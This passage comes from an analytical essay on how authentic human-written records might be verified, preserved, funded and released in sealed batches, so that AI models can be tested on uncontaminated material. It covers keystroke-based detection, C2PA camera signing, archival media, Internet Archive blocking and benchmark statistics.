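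For old records, a reliable date is the strongest of these. It isn't perfect, because a little machine-written text is older than ChatGPT, and it can't help with anything people write now.

Signed statements are easy to obtain, and a false one can have consequences for its author. In 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books, which relies on authors' declarations. The studies of Prolific workers suggest that asking people not to use AI may reduce its use, but that some will use it anyway.

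Supervised writing is stronger evidence, provided the supervisor checks each writer's identity and chooses a topic they couldn't have prepared for. Supervision suits new test answers of a page or two but would be impractical for a book or a year of council minutes.

### What keystrokes reveal

Recording how someone types seems like a cheaper form of supervision. People pause to think and then type in bursts, while a simple program enters text at an even pace. One proposed test divides the standard deviation of the gaps between keystrokes by the average gap. If the average gap is 200 milliseconds and the standard deviation is 180 milliseconds, the result is 0.9.

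*On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (Condrey, 2026) applied this test to 13,000 sessions of people writing essays. The writers scored 0.99 on average and simulated programs scored 0.15, so a threshold of 0.27 separated the two groups perfectly. But the 34 people who copied out an essay by a language model also averaged 0.99, and all of them passed. Everyone also passed in a larger set of 879 sessions in which people copied various texts.

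Forged timings also passed. Condrey trained a small model on human typing to generate realistic gaps between keystrokes, which takes about half an hour on an ordinary graphics card. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would still let through 44% of these forgeries and would reject a third of the real writers. Condrey works for a company in this field, but the exact figures hardly matter for the copying attack because it is so simple.

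*Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) proposes looking for a subtler pattern. When people compose, a long pause is slightly more likely to follow another long pause, and copying shows less of this. The correlation among 300 writers was only 0.111, so one pause explains about 1% of the variation in the next. The paper acknowledges that a program could simulate the pattern. A person could also take the argument from a chatbot and write some of the sentences themselves, which would produce real pauses.

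A full history of drafts would be harder to fake than timings alone, because the changes have to make sense. It would still be weak evidence that a person wrote the text, since someone could ask a model for a series of plausible drafts.

### Cameras that sign their pictures

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) sets a standard for attaching signed information to images and other files. A compatible camera hashes each picture at capture, then signs the hash and details such as the time. Editing software can add a signed list of changes. A viewer's software checks that the file matches the hash and that the signer's certificate comes from an authority on a list C2PA maintains.

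The signature identifies a device, program or organisation, and C2PA acknowledges that the signer need not be human. A camera will correctly sign a photograph of an AI-generated image on a screen. A signed photograph of a page of text is evidence that the page was in front of the lens, but not of who wrote the text.

The system can also fail without such a trick, as it did with Nikon's Z6 III. Nikon added C2PA support to the camera on August 27, 2025. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera would combine several images, including one from a camera without C2PA enabled, and sign the result. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes the flaw. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Nikon suspended the service and told customers that it would invalidate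 every certificate it had issued, so honest photographers also lost their proof.

Even then, online checking tools accepted the pictures because they didn't check by default whether an authority had cancelled a certificate. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* adds that updated cameras kept signing images until their owners connected them to Nikon's service. Timestamps can limit this kind of damage. If a thief steals a signing key in May, a checker can keep accepting pictures with stamps from April. This wouldn't have helped with Nikon's flaw, which had been there from the start, so no earlier period was safe.

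### Proof of personhood

Proof-of-personhood schemes try to give each person one credential, usually without revealing a name. The best known is World, which Sam Altman co-founded. Its device photographs a person's irises and compares a code derived from them with earlier codes, so that nobody can enrol twice.

Such a credential could stop one person from answering a survey a thousand times under different names. A council consulting residents about a disused railway would also need to know where respondents live. But the credential doesn't show that its owner wrote the answer. People can also sell access to their credentials, and journalists reported a market for World accounts in 2023. A buyer who wanted a thousand answers would still have to find a thousand sellers, which makes large-scale fraud more expensive.

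### Proofs that expire

A timestamp from 2026 may be weaker evidence in 2076 if someone has broken the mathematics behind it by then. Researchers produced two files with the same hash under an older function, MD5, in 2004, and under its successor, SHA-1, in 2017. A forger can use such an attack to prepare two versions of a contract, timestamp one and later present the other. As far as is publicly known, nobody can make a new file that matches the hash of a file that was made honestly. An MD5 hash from 2010 is therefore still useful if the person who made the file wasn't planning a fraud.

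Signatures may fail sooner, because a large quantum computer could work out the secret keys behind the most common kinds. In a 2024 draft, NIST proposed ending the use of these signatures by 2035. Replacement signatures tend to be much larger. The IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft standard for website certificates, would save space by letting one signature cover a log of many certificates, each with its own short Merkle proof. A root printed in a newspaper needs no signature, so its value as evidence depends only on the hash function and the surviving copies of the newspaper.

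An archive can renew a timestamp by stamping it again with a newer method before the old one fails. Haber and Stornetta first suggested stamping only the old certificate. They later corrected this with Bayer, because the certificate contains only the document's old hash. Once that hash function fails, a forger might have a second file that matches the same certificate, so the archive has to stamp the document and its certificate together.

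A Merkle tree lets one new stamp cover a million records, but a computer has to read and hash every file again. The archive also has to renew a stamp before anyone breaks the old method, because a stamp added afterwards can't show whether the old certificate was genuine.

### One administrator with all the passwords

In the *Paul Evan Peters Award Lecture*, Reich considers insiders the biggest threat to digital records. She notes that an unknown number of important US government databases had disappeared or changed in the preceding months. The government can change a web page without telling anyone, but to recall a printed document, it had to ask more than 1,000 libraries to withdraw their copies, so the librarians would know.

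Keeping many copies of a record does not protect it if one person can alter them all. Rosenthal, Robertson and colleagues (*Requirements for Digital Preservation Systems*) call for each copy to have its own administrator, so that no single stolen password gives access to every copy. They also warn that failures tend to occur together, because people dealing with a flood or a broken machine make more mistakes than usual.

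An administrator who can rewrite a file can usually rewrite the hash stored next to it. Publishing the root hash elsewhere lets outsiders detect the change, but they still need an independent copy to recover the original.

### Disks, glass and film

Storage media fail at different rates. Rosenthal's *Archival Storage* (2025) reports that his cheap recordable CDs were still readable after more than 20 years. Data centres replace hard disks about every five years because newer disks hold more for the money, although the data on the old ones could last 25. A typical disk may also fail to read up to one bit in 10¹⁵, so reading a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) could produce as many as eight errors. Archives therefore have to keep checking and recopying their files.

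Several companies and laboratories want to make recopying unnecessary. In Microsoft's Project Silica, a laser writes data in hundreds of layers inside a piece of glass, and a microscope reads it. *Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage*, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports storing 4.8 terabytes in a piece 12 centimetres square and 2 millimetres thick. Cheaper borosilicate glass holds 2 terabytes, and accelerated ageing tests suggest the data would last more than 10,000 years.

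One laser beam wrote 25.6 million bits a second, so filling the 4.8-terabyte piece would take about 17 days. Several beams could work in parallel, but the lasers are expensive. Black (2026) reported in *Project Silica* that Microsoft had finished the research in 2025 and that the laser was the only remaining obstacle to a commercial product. In June 2026, 钟 (2026) reported in *我国「玻璃硬盘」率先小规模量产* that glass discs holding 360 terabytes were in small-scale production in China, but named no manufacturer and expected large-scale sales to take another three to five years.

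DNA is further from everyday use. Rosenthal mentions a 2019 demonstration that took 21 hours to write and read back five bytes. The technology has improved since, and Artdaily's *Library to add cutting-edge molecular data storage device carrying digitized collections* (2026) describes a vial that the Library of Congress prepared for a 250-year time capsule. The vial holds a gigabyte, which is still less than an ordinary memory stick holds.

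According to Rosenthal's *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (2026), two IBM researchers told the meeting that tape, hard disks and flash memory would have no viable alternative within ten years. The realistic way to preserve a record until 2036 is therefore to keep copying it.

Records on a permanent medium would still need maintenance. Tadic (2026), in *Digital Preservation Storage Media Requirements*, warns that a disc may outlast every program that can open its files, and that preservation can't be "store and ignore". Reich and Rosenthal think the danger to file formats is exaggerated for web pages and PDFs, because many programs can read them and their formats change very slowly. They are probably right about most text, but Tadic's warning applies more to databases, specialised software and glass storage, since Microsoft's glass system uses machine learning to decode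 microscope images.

The Arctic Code Vault already uses archival film, and each reel holds about 113 gigabytes. Retrieving the data is harder than storing it, and Rosenthal points out that survivors of a disaster would have to cross almost 600 miles of stormy sea from Norway to reach the vault. Film works better as a reference copy. An auditor could search an ordinary digital copy every day and have someone fetch the reel only if the hashes no longer matched.

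## Who could keep such records, and on what terms

A reel of film stored in a disused mine is useful to an auditor only if someone still pays for the mine and knows what is on the reel. No institution exists mainly to keep human records for testing AI, but several do part of this work for other reasons.

### What earlier keepers did and who could do it now

| Function | Who did it in the past | Who could do it now | Where the comparison fails |
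|---|---|---|---|
| Copying to separate places | Monasteries that borrowed one another's books | Library networks such as LOCKSS, web archives | Copies in different cities may share software, a password or a lawsuit |
| Correction | Cassiodorus's monks, Sugi's team in Korea | Test builders, outside reviewers | Scribes changed the text itself, but an auditor needs the old record left alone |
| Cataloguing of origin | Chinese cataloguers of Buddhist scriptures | Libraries, university data projects | The web is far too large for people to catalogue page by page |
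| Custody | Royal and public record offices | National archives and libraries | The keeper may depend on a company whose models it helps to test |
| Steady funding | Monastic estates, caliphs, emperors | Governments, universities, foundations, AI developers | A monastery could live on its land for centuries, while most grants last a few years |

Records for testing AI are probably safer in institutions that historians, lawyers and genealogists also need, even if those institutions take longer to give testers what they want. An archive that existed only for testing AI would have few other readers to notice damage or object to budget cuts. Much of the evidence historians now use was a by-product of other work, such as monks copying the Psalms for prayer and the Exchequer keeping accounts to collect the king's money.

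### Why newspapers block the Internet Archive

The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library in San Francisco, has collected web pages since 1996. Its Wayback Machine has more than a trillion dated snapshots. For an ordinary page from 2021, a snapshot may be the only independent evidence of what was on it.

In January 2026 Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, found 241 news sites in nine countries that tell the Archive's crawlers (the programs that collect pages) to stay away. USA Today Co., the largest American newspaper chain, owned 87% of them, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. The Nieman Lab reporters Deck and Tameez (2026) repeated the count in May. Their article, *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*, lists the total as 382 sites, 342 of them local. About 80% belonged to USA Today Co.,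 and 93% of the total were American.

Some of the increase comes from Deck and Tameez checking more sites and adding a crawler to their list. The list also includes a crawler name that the Archive says it doesn't use. The count therefore better indicates how many publishers want to keep the Archive out than how many pages the Archive is missing.

Publishers also differ in what they block. *The New York Times* blocks the Wayback Machine's crawlers. According to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026), *The Guardian* allows them but keeps its articles out of the Wayback Machine's search interface. Copies may therefore exist that readers can't easily reach.

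The publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Archive without paying. A *Times* spokesperson complained that the Wayback Machine gives "unfettered access to Times content", and USA Today Co. said it was protecting its intellectual property. *The Guardian* acted after seeing in its logs how often the Archive's crawler visited. It had no documented case of an AI company taking its articles this way, and by May no publisher had confirmed such a case to Nieman Lab.

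Mark Graham, director of the Wayback Machine, called these concerns "understandable, but unfounded" in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026). He wrote that the Archive limits how fast anyone can download pages and watches for new patterns of scraping. The Archive's terms allow use only for scholarship and research.

Calling publishers' concern about copying through the Archive "unfounded" goes too far. A publisher would have trouble documenting such copying, because the requests go to the Archive's servers and never appear in the publisher's logs. In 2023 *The Washington Post* analysed C4, a collection of web text that Google had used to train AI models, and found that the Wayback Machine's address ranked 187th by size among some 15 million sites.

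But blocking the Archive probably does little to stop AI companies, which can find the same articles elsewhere. A website operator who commented on the first Techdirt article said AI crawlers got around every block by moving to new networks.

The harm to the record is more certain. *The New York Times* will presumably keep its own archive, but Fortune (2026) points out that an outside copy lets readers see when an outlet has revised a published story. Local papers' archives are in more danger, because more than 2,100 American newspapers have closed since 2004. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter in New York State, told Nieman Lab's readers in a petition that he relies heavily on archived articles from outlets that no longer exist.

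The website operator also suggested a compromise: publishers would send the Archive a private feed that stayed closed for an agreed period. This would preserve the articles without giving AI companies a new way to get them.

### Legal deposit

Techdirt's *Blocking The Internet Archive Won't Stop AI* (2026) compares blocking the Archive to a newspaper forbidding libraries to keep copies. In many countries a print publisher can't do that, because legal deposit laws require it to give copies to designated libraries. France introduced the first such law in 1537. Britain has six deposit libraries, which since 2013 have also been able to copy British websites without asking permission.

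Readers usually have to visit a deposit library to see the digital copies that British publishers deposit, and only one person in each library can view a given item at a time. These limits make the collection a poor source of training data, but they also mean that an auditor with 500 questions to check would need a special arrangement.

Deposit in six libraries is also less of a safeguard than it seems. When criminals attacked the British Library's computers in October 2023, readers in Oxford and Cambridge lost access to digital deposits too, because the libraries shared a system.

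Legal deposit is weaker in the United States. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that the government couldn't make Valancourt Books, a small publisher, hand over free copies under threat of fines, because that would be taking its property without compensation.

Deposit also covers only published work, so it misses most letters, minutes and laboratory notebooks. And deposit libraries take in books generated by chatbots as well as books written by people.

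### Universities and government testers

Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative published the million library books that TypewriterLM mostly learned from, and it documents their provenance well. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) kept each volume's library barcode, so anyone can trace a passage to a particular book. HathiTrust, a partnership of libraries, has a second copy of the scans. But the team found a usable date for only 68% of the collection. They left journals out of that count because of the catalogue dates that later misled TypewriterLM's developers.

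In September 2026 the initiative and the Boston Public Library released text from 1,473,635 newspaper pages printed between 1795 and 1930. *Historical newspapers dataset released* (English, 2026) mentions that AI did some of the transcription, so an auditor would also need the page images. The library says it has tens of millions of newspaper pages on microfilm and has digitised about three million. The undigitised pages would be better material for a test, since models are less likely to have been trained on them.

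Universities can also protect records from changes by governments. Harvard's Library Innovation Lab copied more than 311,000 datasets linked from data.gov, the US government's data catalogue. In an announcement quoted by the writer Molly White, the lab invited others to copy the collection. Its *Public Data Project* is working on ways for institutions to help one another preserve records. But such projects depend on grants and a few enthusiastic people, and a university may lose interest when those people leave.

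Government AI institutes have secure computers and working relationships with developers, which most libraries lack. The UK AI Security Institute tests some models before their release, but it concentrates on dangerous abilities, and developers give it access voluntarily. Both the British and American institutes changed names and priorities in 2025, within two years of their founding. They would be good users of a long-term archive, but making either one the only keeper would be risky.

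A newer American programme is closer to what auditors need. In July 2026 NIST (2026) launched its AI Technology Evaluation, in which one group supplies unpublished data and another supplies models to test on it. NIST posts every result with the name of the organisation that submitted the model. The initial tasks involve quantum devices, human genes and public-safety video, with language tasks to follow. NIST's *FAQs* caution that results from so few tasks may not apply to new data. A developer who expects a bad result can also choose not to take part.

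### What an answer key could learn from peanut butter

NIST also sells more than 1,300 reference materials, including jars of peanut butter. A food laboratory can analyse the peanut butter and compare its results with the values on NIST's certificate. If they differ by more than the stated uncertainty, something is wrong with the laboratory's method.

One scientist NIST quotes says customers pay mainly for the uncertainty, "what's after the plus or minus." Few answer keys include a similar estimate. A certificate for a set of test questions could list the source documents, the people who checked them and the estimated share of wrong answers in the key. An auditor needs that estimate to correct a score for those mistakes.

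Chemists can trace their measurements to international units, but no such unit exists for the accuracy of a newspaper report. However, NIST also distributes materials that typically have no stated value, so that several laboratories can measure them and compare results. Questions of judgment could be handled the same way, for example by having separate panels of people rate the same research proposals.

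Peanut butter also stays useful after the whole industry has read the certificate. A test question may not.

### Open, sealed and released in stages

If an archive is open, developers can train on it. If it is closed, outsiders have to trust its keeper. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, object that a private benchmark leaves one organisation in control of the questions, the scoring and who may take the test. There are several ways to divide the difference:

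| Arrangement | Who sees the records | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open archive | Everyone | Everything | Developers can train on it |
| Sealed deposit | The keeper | Whether the files still match published hashes | Wrong answers can go unnoticed |
| Supervised access | Approved people or programs | Whatever the keeper lets them examine | It is slow, and someone may leak the records |
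| Staged release | The keeper first, everyone later | Everything, after a delay | Each batch works only once |

Supervised access already works in some fields. HathiTrust lets researchers analyse copyrighted books under tight restrictions, according to *Multi-level computational methods for interdisciplinary research in the HathiTrust Digital Library* (2017). NIST tests companies' face recognition software on photographs the companies can't see. One test used 26.6 million portraits, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that NIST didn't need the companies' source code or training data. Biometric Update reported that when NIST started a continuous version of the test in 2017, it let each developer submit software at most once every 120 days. This made it harder to improve a score through repeated attempts.

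A leading language model is harder to test this way. It needs expensive computers, and its owner may not want to hand it over. The keeper can instead send the questions to the owner's servers, but then has to assume that the questions may have leaked.

Test questions can be released in stages. Wohnig and colleagues propose replacing a fixed share of the questions every round and allowing the replaced ones to be released for research. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes making release compulsory after a single sealed exam.

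### How long 10,000 questions last

Suppose a library has 10,000 sealed questions based on unpublished records. It divides them at random into 20 batches of 500 and publishes a hash of each batch. In each round it tests every participating model on one batch within a few days, then publishes the questions, answers and evidence. The collection lasts 20 rounds, which is five years at four rounds a year or 20 years at one.

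If a model scores 80%, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. That is enough to tell an 80% model from a 90% one. A model that scores 80% in one round and 83% in the next may not have improved, because the margin for the difference between two separate rounds is about five points. Testing the old model again on the new batch would give a better comparison.

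Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. With batches of 2,000, the margin would be about 1.8 percentage points, but the collection would last only five rounds.

The questions also need to be fairly independent. Suppose each batch has five questions on each of 100 documents, and the correlation between a model's errors on the same document is 0.2. By the formula for correlated judges, the 500 questions count as about 278 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to 4.7 points. Questions about the same document should still go in the same batch, since publishing one would expose the evidence for the others.

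Outsiders can also use each release to learn about the questions that are still sealed. The library assigned questions to batches at random, so if reviewers find 25 wrong answers in the first batch, or 5%, the error rate in the remaining batches is probably between 3% and 7%. The library can then look for the same kinds of mistake in the sealed batches and correct them, as long as it publishes new hashes and records what it changed.

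Even so, scores in later rounds may rise without any leak, because developers can study the released batches and train their models on similar questions. Adding 500 new questions each round would keep the collection going and let it cover recent events, but the library would have to make sure that people wrote the new evidence.

### Copyright and privacy

Copyright law gives libraries some room to preserve and analyse works. In the US, a library can make up to three copies of a published work to replace one that is damaged, lost or in an obsolete format, if it can't buy a replacement at a fair price. A 2019 EU directive lets research organisations and cultural institutions copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them for scientific research, and publishers can't take this right away by contract. Commercial users can also copy works for analysis, unless the publisher refuses.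 A university auditor in the EU may therefore be able to copy and analyse works that a private auditing firm can't.

The main advantage of legal deposit over these exceptions is that it obliges publishers to provide access. The exceptions also might not allow a library to publish whole articles when it releases a batch. The library could instead publish the question, a short quotation and a reference, and let reviewers read the full article on site.

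Private letters and medical files are the least likely records to be in training data, and the people in them may have good reasons to keep them out. European privacy law gives archives in the public interest some exemptions but still protects those people's rights. If an archive has to delete a letter, it can keep the letter's hash so auditors can still check the other documents in the same Merkle tree.

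Burden and colleagues add that a large central store would be an attractive target for attackers, who could publish people's secrets or corrupt the data. Testing an AI takes far fewer records than training one, so an archive kept for testing can reduce the risk by not collecting everything.

### A right to uncontaminated data

Burden and his co-authors want developers to have access to human data from before AI text became common. They worry that companies with large collections from before 2022 will have a lasting advantage over newcomers. One of their proposals is a "data trustee" that would store this material and gather more while it can. Developers would pay a fee that might depend on the training's commercial value, and some of the money could go to the people whose work was in the collection. They compare this to international agreements under which users of plant genes share the benefits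 with the countries that supplied them.

Existing law offers little help in getting data that a company withholds. Under EU competition law, a newcomer would have to show that the company dominates the relevant market, is abusing its position by withholding the data, and has no good justification for doing so. Burden and colleagues consider these requirements very hard to meet. Auditors would have an even weaker case, because these rules mainly protect competition and an auditor isn't trying to sell a rival model.

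The proposal also conflicts with testing, because if the trustee let every developer train on the whole collection, nobody could use it as unseen material. The trustee would have to hold some records back from the start, preferably whole groups of related documents. Holding back a few thousand would barely reduce the training data and would leave enough for years of tests. A right for independent auditors to use records only for testing would also cost publishers much less than a right to train on them.

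### Who pays

In October 2026, *The New York Times*, the news agency AFP and *The Economist* were among more than 40 publishers that joined SPUR, a coalition that sets standards for how AI companies use and pay for news (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*). Publishers that earn money from their archives might be more willing to let libraries keep copies, or they might guard their archives more closely, as Reddit did when it blocked the Internet Archive while selling its users' posts to AI companies.

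A test archive could pay a flat fee for each record it uses. Paying people to write new material is riskier because some will use a chatbot, as the studies of online workers found.

The sums needn't be large. If each question costs $100 to write and double-check, four batches of 500 questions a year would cost $200,000. A $5 million endowment that pays out 4% a year would cover that indefinitely, though not the staff and storage. An endowment is also the nearest modern equivalent to a monastery's land, because it provides income without a grant that has to be renewed every three years.

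AI developers could easily afford this, but they are also the companies being tested. Microsoft and OpenAI supported Institutional Books with gifts that Cargnelutti and colleagues describe as unrestricted. Such gifts are a reasonable way to fund a public collection of old books, but they would be much less suitable for sealed questions, especially after OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath gave it access to most of the problems. Developers could instead pay into a common fund on terms fixed in advance, with no say over the questions and no right to see them early.

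Government funding avoids this conflict but creates another when the government itself uses the AI system. A tax office, for example, shouldn't be the only keeper of the records that could show its chatbot gave people bad advice.

### Whose records get kept

Even a well-funded archive can keep only what somebody recorded. English, German and French account for 75% of the text in Institutional Books. Chinese, Arabic and Hindi aren't among its ten most common languages. A program detected 379 languages, but 149 of them had no more than about a million tokens each, the equivalent of four or five average volumes.

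If a library chose 500 questions in proportion to this text, about 219 would be in English and five in Hebrew, the tenth most common language. A model could fail all five Hebrew questions and lose only one percentage point overall. To measure the model's performance in Hebrew as precisely as its overall performance, the library would need about 500 Hebrew questions. It would therefore have to set a quota for each language it wanted to test and pay people to find or make records where few exist.

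Surviving records also represent some social classes better than others. A landowner may have left letters, accounts and a will, while his servant appears only in a parish register or a court file that someone else wrote. A model that does well on such records may describe magistrates' views of servants accurately without being able to do the same for the servants' own views.

More recording isn't always welcome. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has decades of recordings of Māori speakers. It has refused to give technology companies free use of them, preferring to build language tools itself for the benefit of the people who made the recordings. An outside archive that wanted to test models in Māori would do better to let the broadcaster keep the recordings and run the test.

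Whoever chooses the questions also has power over the results. Wohnig and colleagues give the example of two models that can each solve half of a large set of problems. A keeper that picked only problems that the first model solves and the second doesn't would give them scores of 100% and 0%, even if every document was genuine and every answer in the key was correct. The keeper couldn't do this if it published its selection rules before testing anything and let another institution draw the batches at random.
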